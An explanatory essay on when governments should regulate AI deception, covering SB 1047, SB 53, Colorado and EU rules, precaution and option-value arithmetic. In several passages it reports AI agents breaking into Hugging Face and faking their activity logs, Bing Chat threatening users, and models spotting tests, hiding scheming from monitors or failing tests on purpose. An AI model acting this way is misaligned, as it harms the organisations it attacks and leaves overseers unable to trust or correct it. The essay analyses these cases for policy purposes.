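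A clean record is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 28% risk of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 5% chance of flying safely nine times in a row. However, the example is not purely one of missing evidence, because engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and warned against the launch, but managers overruled them.

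The harms that researchers have measured so far look mostly reversible. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, corrections undid the false beliefs, and the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had largely faded within ten months. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, call estimating the probability of a catastrophe "not meaningful" because there are no past data. If they are right, "could be irreversible" is a very easy standard to meet, and an opponent of regulation could say that the effects of a bad law could be irreversible too.

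Researchers could only measure reversible harms, because no ethics board would let them leave people permanently deceived. A lack of past data does not show that a risk is small. Even without a precise probability of escape, it is clear that an escaped model would be harder to put right than a wrong fare.

The premise is therefore strongest for scheming, where a model might hide its actions until it was too late to stop it, and weaker for the ordinary falsehoods of chatbots. A fatal dose of paracetamol is irreversible for the person who takes it, but a government can still change the rules after the first cases. It may be unable to do so after losing control of an advanced AI system.

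### Evidence that only companies can supply

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence of AI risks is indispensable, but argue that a government that demands it before making any rules will find it harder to get. They were responding to a group of researchers and politicians who want "evidence-based AI policy". In the group's best-known statement, 17 researchers argue that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

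One of their examples is Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes became deceptive or aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. Other developers could have learned from such a report.

Companies also have reasons not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help a claimant's lawyer. A company that never looks for deception in its models has no findings to hand over in a lawsuit. If every developer had to document its risks and precautions, a company could no longer protect itself by not keeping records, and courts could compare a careless company's records with those of its competitors.

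Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as food law may ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, and the equivalent in food law is a nutrition label. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on systems that can deceive is substantive, while a duty to report incidents is a process rule. Uncertainty about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it makes reporting more useful.

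They list 15 process measures, including registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since added several through SB 53.

Critics can point out that companies now disclose a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI published how often its coding agent did things users would object to, and Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal tools. But companies choose what to publish and can withdraw voluntary access. A legal duty does not guarantee good evidence either. California decided that SB 53 did not require a report on the break-in at Hugging Face, which is a reason to draft the duty better. Apart from this weakness, the premise is the best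 supported of the four.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the downsides of regulation. They call the downside of making companies register large models "practically negligible", which is fair, but their list also includes labels on AI-generated content. Altay and Gilardi found that such labels made readers doubt true headlines as much as false ones. Another worry is that process rules will produce information that leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

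They also object that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect, which their article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because the 17 researchers also called for incident reporting and a registry.

### Better deceivers leave fewer traces

With most products, waiting brings clearer evidence. Doctors, for example, learn more about a drug's side effects as more patients take it. Waiting may not bring clearer evidence of scheming, because scheming involves concealment.

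Suppose AI agents deceive their developers 1,000 times in a year, and the developers notice and record 30% of the cases, or 300. The next year, more capable agents do it 3,000 times, but the developers notice only 10% and again record 300. A regulator who looks only at the records would conclude that nothing has changed. Tests may not reveal the increase either, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

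Since 2025, however, waiting has made the evidence much clearer. Within a year, OpenAI went from reporting no consequential scheming in its production traffic to disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. Detection is also improving, since developers can now use AI to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs of misbehaviour.

The deceptions that people find are the ones that failed to stay hidden. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They were not very good at hiding, because some of them also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, which a more careful model might not have done.

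The premise can easily become unfalsifiable. Someone already convinced of it can treat many detected deceptions as proof of danger, and few as proof that the models have learned to hide. To avoid this, researchers could deliberately train some models to conceal something, mix them with ordinary models and measure what share of the concealing models the developer's monitors catch. If that share stayed at 30% as models became more capable, waiting would bring clearer evidence. If it fell to 10%, the premise would be right. Until someone runs such tests on each new generation of models, the premise is a plausible but unproven worry, though it is a good reason to fund the tests now.

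### Acting before habits are fixed

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but cannot yet tell which of the technology's effects will matter. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of early ignorance, he mentioned a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

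People often cite the Collingridge dilemma in favour of early rules, because a technology is harder to control once it is widely used. But its harms are also harder to foresee while it is new, so early rules can target the wrong ones. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission identified dust from the roads as the main problem with cars, and rules based on its findings would have focused on dust. California's 2018 bot law had a similar fault, since it covered only bots that sell things or influence votes and did nothing for a lonely teenager who believed a chatbot was human.

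The argument for acting early is stronger if the first standards tend to last, though a bad standard could last as long as a good one. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that the core of the first truthfulness standards might persist for decades, much as a constitution does, while AI came to produce a large share of the world's communication. They wanted people to work out those standards carefully before a scandal led to a hasty reaction.

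Industries also gain political power as they grow. In 2025, while California was considering SB 53, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cited a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties within a year. Two new super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had also formed to oppose AI regulation, one belonging to Meta and the other backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The bill then lost its audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law ended up weaker after the industry lobbied against it.

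However, regulation became easier to pass in 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. Politicians who had resisted strict rules also began to propose them. This happened because AI agents had attacked a real company, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that the first serious incident will leave no chance to regulate afterwards. Regulating in response to an incident also carries the danger that Evans and colleagues described. Sanders and Casar announced their bill within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill's ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every capable model.

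Early rules do seem to last in the sense that other governments copy them. New York and Illinois chose the same basic approach as California. But legislatures can also improve on an early law without repealing it, as California did when it left the intent requirement out of its 2026 rules for companion chatbots. Early rules tend to last, which is a reason to make them simple rather than detailed.

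### Weak and strong precaution

Arguments for regulating before harms are proven often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Its weak and strong versions lead to very different policies.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a statement of this kind in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The strong version reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something that might cause harm must first show that it is safe, and the government should prevent it until they do. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, comes close to this. So does Park and colleagues' proposal that developers delay release until tests have proved a system trustworthy.

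Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepted the weak version, since governments often act without certainty. He argued that the strong version gives no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. If a government must not allow anything that might cause serious harm, it cannot allow a dangerous product, but it also cannot adopt a regulation that might cause harm. The principle therefore forbids regulation, inaction and every compromise between them.

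For example, nobody can prove that a chatbot that answers medical questions will never recommend 8 grams of paracetamol, so the strong principle forbids its release. But the principle also forbids banning the chatbot, because some people who would have got the right dose from it will guess and get it wrong. It forbids safety tests too, because Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Sunstein thought people overlook this paralysis because they concentrate on the most vivid risks and forget the others. A rogue AI, for instance, is easier to picture than a patient who never got an answer.

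Defenders can narrow the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein accepted a version of that. He thought that when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, it could be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, after considering what the precaution itself would cost. The narrower principle strengthens the case for precaution more for scheming than for paracetamol. It does not settle the matter, because opponents of a pause also predict a catastrophe, in which a hostile country builds the most powerful AI first.

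Casper and colleagues end with a warning from S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and later regretted helping the company to delay action on smoking. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with tobacco is limited, because researchers had already linked smoking to large numbers of deaths by 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence. No comparable evidence exists for AI catastrophes. Green's point supports the weak principle, which is enough to justify incident reports, whistleblower protection and tests, but a ban on systems that might deceive requires something much closer to the strong principle.

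### The bill that California vetoed

In 2024, California had a chance to act early when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, by a wide margin. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, and to modified versions with an investment of at least $10 million.

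A developer would have had duties from the start of training:

- **Shutdown.** It had to be able to switch the model off completely before it began to train it, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* explains.
- **Safety plan.** It had to write and publish a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was complying.
- **Release.** It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack.
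- **Incident reports.** It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.
- **Liability.** The attorney general could sue if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so at least $10 million at the maximum, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came round after its authors made changes. The opposition of three of the largest AI companies makes it hard to believe what many opponents had claimed, that the bill was a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors.

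Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of opposing a state bill. The members wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom of California objected mainly to the bill's threshold, arguing that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used. According to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill*, it would have applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The article adds that he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Michigan Public (2024) reported a concern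 that strict rules would burden Californian companies in the global AI race.

In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

### Whether SB 1047 would have mattered in 2026

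After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Wiener, who has since won a seat in Congress, told Mission Local that the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047" because the bill had several triggers. He has a good case on reporting, since the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and did not require deception. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That could have mattered in the weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour but the company's leaders did not understand its significance.

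But an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 has a similar condition, and OpenAI could have argued that agents looking for test answers were far from causing $500 million of damage. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would not have helped, since it exempted a developer's own training and evaluation of a model. The shutdown duty would probably have changed little, because OpenAI was running the models itself but did not understand what they were doing. An outside auditor might have asked which systems the agents could reach, but that is a guess. California still sued OpenAI under older laws.

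The incident also bears on Newsom's reasons for the veto. A threshold based on size would probably have covered the models in the attack, which were among OpenAI's most capable. Rules based on how a system is used could easily have missed them, because the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for the public. Newsom's warning about small models may still prove right, but small models did not cause the July incident.

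In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules for outside evaluation, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch". Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that he had rejected some of these measures two years earlier. The order did not itself require a kill switch, and Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, notes that one might not be technically feasible. That objection applies mainly to models whose weights have spread beyond the developer.

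The recommendations came in November, and none is law yet. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on the plan, was also among the 17 researchers who had asked for strong evidence before heavy commitments.

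Newsom can argue that he waited for evidence, got it and acted, and that nobody died because of the delay. The R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* questions whether he has kept to his own standard, and criticises an earlier order from March 2026 for imposing strict requirements without the analysis he had demanded in his veto. Wiener can answer that the evidence was an attack, and that the state had no power at the time to make OpenAI report it.

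Newsom's veto was only partly reasonable under Casper and colleagues' distinction. In 2024 there was a case for postponing the bill's ban on risky releases and its large fines, because nobody could say with confidence which models were dangerous. But that uncertainty was no reason to reject the safety protocols, audits and incident reports, which would have begun to produce the evidence Newsom wanted.

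## Arguments for waiting, and rules made to be revised

People who want governments to wait can accept that some AI deception is dangerous and still argue that a rule written next year would be better than one written now. Researchers are quickly learning how and when AI systems deceive, and a definition written today may miss the real problem. Legislatures rarely repeal bad rules. Compliance costs small companies proportionately more than large ones. And the law on fraud, consumer protection and product liability already covers much of the deception that occurs.

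Recent experience partly supports the points about learning and definitions. Anyone who wanted in 2025 to stop chatbots from covertly steering voters did not yet have Velez and colleagues' finding that eight weeks of such steering moved opinion by about one point. California's legislators wrote SB 53's clause on deceptive models that year, and the state reads the clause as not covering the first serious break-in by AI agents. But a broader clause would have covered it, so the legislators could have avoided that mistake without waiting.

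### What a year's delay is worth

Economists call the benefit of putting off a decision until more is known its option value. Suppose that a rule on some AI system would cost $10 million a year. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and in a year everyone will know whether it is. The government can adopt the rule now, or wait a year and adopt it only if the system proves dangerous. If it can also repeal a needless rule at once, it will have the right policy from the second year on whatever it does now, so only the first year is at stake. Let *H* be the harm that the rule would avert in that year if the system is dangerous. Acting now is worthwhile if:

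10% × *H* > $10 million, or *H* > $100 million

Now suppose that repeal is difficult, and that a needless rule has an even chance of surviving for another five years, at a cost of $50 million. The system is harmless with a probability of 90%, so acting early has an additional expected cost of 0.9 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $22.5 million. The condition becomes:

10% × *H* > $32.5 million, or *H* > $325 million

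The $22.5 million is the option value that the government gives up by acting early. Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner, because *H* then has to include the damage in later years. If nobody could stop damage of $40 million a year for ten years, the total would be $400 million, enough to justify acting now.

The result also changes if waiting reveals nothing. After a year the chance of danger is still 10%, and the government faces the same choice again. It will never discover that a rule was needless, so the difficulty of repeal doesn't matter. Over six years the rule costs $60 million and averts expected harm of 10% × 6 × *H*, if the yearly harm stays the same. The rule is therefore worthwhile if *H* exceeds $100 million, as in the simplest case. If a dangerous system would do $200 million of harm a year, the government should act now unless a year's delay will show whether the system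 is dangerous.

### Two models of learning about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a similar choice about how fast society should adopt a new technology. In the model, an economy can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If a disaster happens, some sectors that have already adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should switch.

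In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly, since they bear only part of that damage.

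In this model, evidence arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through real use.

Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 40 in each. The expected value of using it for one period is 10 − 12, or −2, so a cautious government would refuse. But if using the system in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, the government can withdraw a harmful one and keep a safe one. The second period is then worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, and the trial gains 5 overall. If a laboratory could find out during the first period whether the system is harmful, waiting would be better still, with a gain of 7. If nobody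 could withdraw the system once people had started using it, the trial would lose 2 in each period.

Gans therefore concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, an optimistic government should start more slowly, but a mildly pessimistic one may still gain from a limited trial.

Gans's case for learning by doing applies to most chatbot falsehoods, because developers can correct them and many appear only when real people use the chatbot. Neither model fits scheming well. Gans notes that laboratory results are useful if the technology behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, but an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In both models, a lack of bad news also counts as good news, which is an unsafe assumption if an AI system can hide what it does.

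Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes the main point of Gans's paper as "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill does badly by this standard because it could end without anyone having learned more about deception.

### Colorado and the EU change their minds

Colorado has tested whether a legislature can correct an early AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on AI, though it dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan rather than deception. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and wanted others to help refine it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

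Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to postpone the act until June 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. xAI then challenged the act in court. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing it on 27 April 2026, before the constitutional claims were decided. After two years without agreement on changes, senators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May.

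The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them, and gives those people some rights to correct their data and ask for a human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what legislators removed:

- the duty of care to avoid discrimination
- risk management programmes
- impact assessments
- reports to the attorney general.

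Colorado never put the original act into practice, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. The new duties start in January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first version.

The European Union also postponed some of its AI rules shortly before they were due to apply. Its first amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the start date for many duties on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One aim was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed before the duties began, according to Danish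 Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

This supports the argument for waiting, because the EU set duties before anyone had worked out how companies should meet them. The late change also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that had counted on a delay, so companies may count on another delay as the next deadline approaches.

Both legislatures changed their rules before companies had to follow them, so neither case suggests that early rules are nearly impossible to undo. Rules already in force may be harder to change. *Law Proofing the Future*, a legal article, calls this problem "ossification", in which agencies face so many procedural steps that they become unable or unwilling to update their rules. The even chance of a needless rule surviving, used in the earlier calculation, therefore looks too high for a law that has not taken effect, but could be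 about right for a long-standing agency rule.

### Whether compliance favours large companies

The best evidence that regulation burdens small companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The fall in new apps may matter more, since nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular. The researchers also estimated that consumers' benefits from apps would fall by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

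Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules, more than 700,000 in 2017, which makes it harder to isolate the law's effect. But Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found a similar pattern in a different market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated.

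These studies have little bearing on SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They are more relevant to rules without a size limit, such as Article 50's disclosure duties or Park and colleagues' proposal to treat every deceptive system as high-risk. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's new law also has no exemption for small companies and applies to nonprofits too.

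Business groups have asked Colorado for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules, which also cover chatbots. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber also objected that the state had published no figures on what compliance would cost. This complaint is fair, because nobody can weigh a rule's costs against its benefits without estimating both. EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules in the same consultation.

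### Existing law and the case for resilience

Existing law covers much AI deception, such as fraud and false advertising, but it mostly applies after something has gone wrong. It does not generally require developers to check whether a model is hiding something, so the argument for relying on existing law is weakest for models that deceive their developers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They want governments to prepare for harms that nobody can yet measure by favouring policies that would help whichever forecast proves right, and by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many people would then depend on the same few systems, and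 a single failure could hurt them all.

Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, shows how this would work. A model often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. Delaying unusually large bank transfers also protects customers from fraudsters who run downloaded models at home and would hardly be affected by a rule on developers.

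Gans also favours investment that would limit the damage from AI. He suggests, for example, an archive of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later expose AI forgeries of the past. However, he adds that the better society can limit a harm, the less it gains from adopting AI quickly to find out whether the harm is real.

Resilience helps less when a model deceives its own developer, because the public cannot prepare for something the developer has not noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor considered a catastrophe from a model with the wrong goals the most speculative of the risks they discussed, but they were writing more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their approach also allows some early regulation, since they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

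### Rules that expire

If the main danger of acting early is that a bad rule will last, legislators can add a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the earlier calculation, a clause that cut a needless rule's chance of survival from 50% to 10% would lower the threshold for early action from $325 million to $145 million.

But a sunset clause can end a rule that people need. If a dangerous system would do $200 million of harm a year, five years without the rule would cause $1 billion in harm and save $50 million in compliance costs, a net loss of $950 million. With a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and a 20% chance that a divided legislature fails to renew a necessary rule, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $950 million, or $19 million. The clause saves only $18 million by removing needless rules, so in this case it does slightly more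 harm than good.

A sunset clause does not guarantee that a rule will end. Congress attached sunset clauses to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset can also end a rule because Congress fails to renew it, as happened after ten years to the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons. S. 2938, the federal testing bill, would face the same risk of lapsing after seven years.

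A sunset clause will make Colorado's new law stricter in 2030. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, but not if the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in January 2030, so companies that want to keep the 60-day period will have to persuade legislators to renew it.

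Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many companies received this chance and how many failed to use it. The reports would help legislators judge whether the leniency worked, but the reporting duty is in the same part of the law as the leniency and lapses on the same day, so there will be only two. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the first year of work on the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

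### Thresholds and duties that adjust

Other laws leave the rule in place but change whom it covers. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, and a law with its threshold set at 10^26 would no longer cover it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Lieu's shutdown bill would let the responsible department update the definitions itself, which is faster but lets officials extend the law to companies that legislators never meant to cover.

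Legislators can also tie duties to test results. For example, if a model's monitor missed more than ten of 1,000 secret attempts at a forbidden task, a law could let the developer keep using the model but require full logs and a person's approval for its riskier actions. If the monitor missed more than 50, an outside reviewer would have to examine the model before the company used it further. Legislators would not have to predict when models will become dangerous, and developers whose models stayed easy to monitor would pay only for the tests.

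This approach depends on the quality of the tests. A model may fail one on purpose, and a developer that wants to avoid a duty has reason to choose a test that is unlikely to trigger it. People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a line, as METR's November review of Anthropic's models showed. Evidence from real use should therefore be able to trigger the same duties. For instance, a developer that discovered a model altering its logs would have to bring in the outside reviewer, whatever the test results.

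Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which rules vary by sector. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage can adopt the technology freely, while the most dangerous sectors have to wait until it looks safer. For example, AI agents might draft reports for years before anyone was allowed to use them to run a power grid. Regulators would need some idea of which sectors are dangerous. As an example of such knowledge, Acemoglu and Lensman cite the EU's high-risk categories, though the EU has since postponed the duties attached to them.

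### Rules that gather evidence first

In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure, as a way to ease the dilemma.

The earlier example shows what such a rule could be worth. A dangerous system would again do $200 million of harm a year. Suppose that nobody will learn whether it is dangerous unless the government imposes a reporting duty, which costs $1 million and settles the question within a year. The table gives the expected benefit of each policy over six years, after subtracting its costs:

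| Policy | Lawmakers always act on evidence of danger | Lawmakers act on it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for all six years, no reporting | $60 million | $60 million |
| Reporting first, then a strict rule if the system is dangerous | $94 million | $46.5 million |
| Strict rule and reporting together from the start | $81.5 million | $81.5 million |

Reporting first is the best policy if lawmakers reliably act on what they learn, even though it leaves the public unprotected for the first year. If the chance that they act is below about 87%, the combined policy is better. The combined policy does well, even allowing for the chance that a needless rule stays in place, because the strict rule is already in force if the system proves dangerous.

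The main criticism of evidence-first rules is that they postpone protection, which lawmakers may then never provide. California's plans for mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns, for example, are still only recommendations. Those recommendations followed an attack that OpenAI disclosed publicly, so they are not good evidence that reporting under SB 53 leads to action.

Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. Some contributors to their report have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome: one writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser at OpenAI.

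Legislators could answer much of the criticism by deciding in advance what happens after the evidence-gathering stage. A law might require only reports for two years, then make independent testing compulsory unless the legislature voted to cancel it. If legislators did nothing, protection would increase, as it will when Colorado's 60-day period expires. They could still postpone the date, as Colorado and the EU both did, but only by a public vote.
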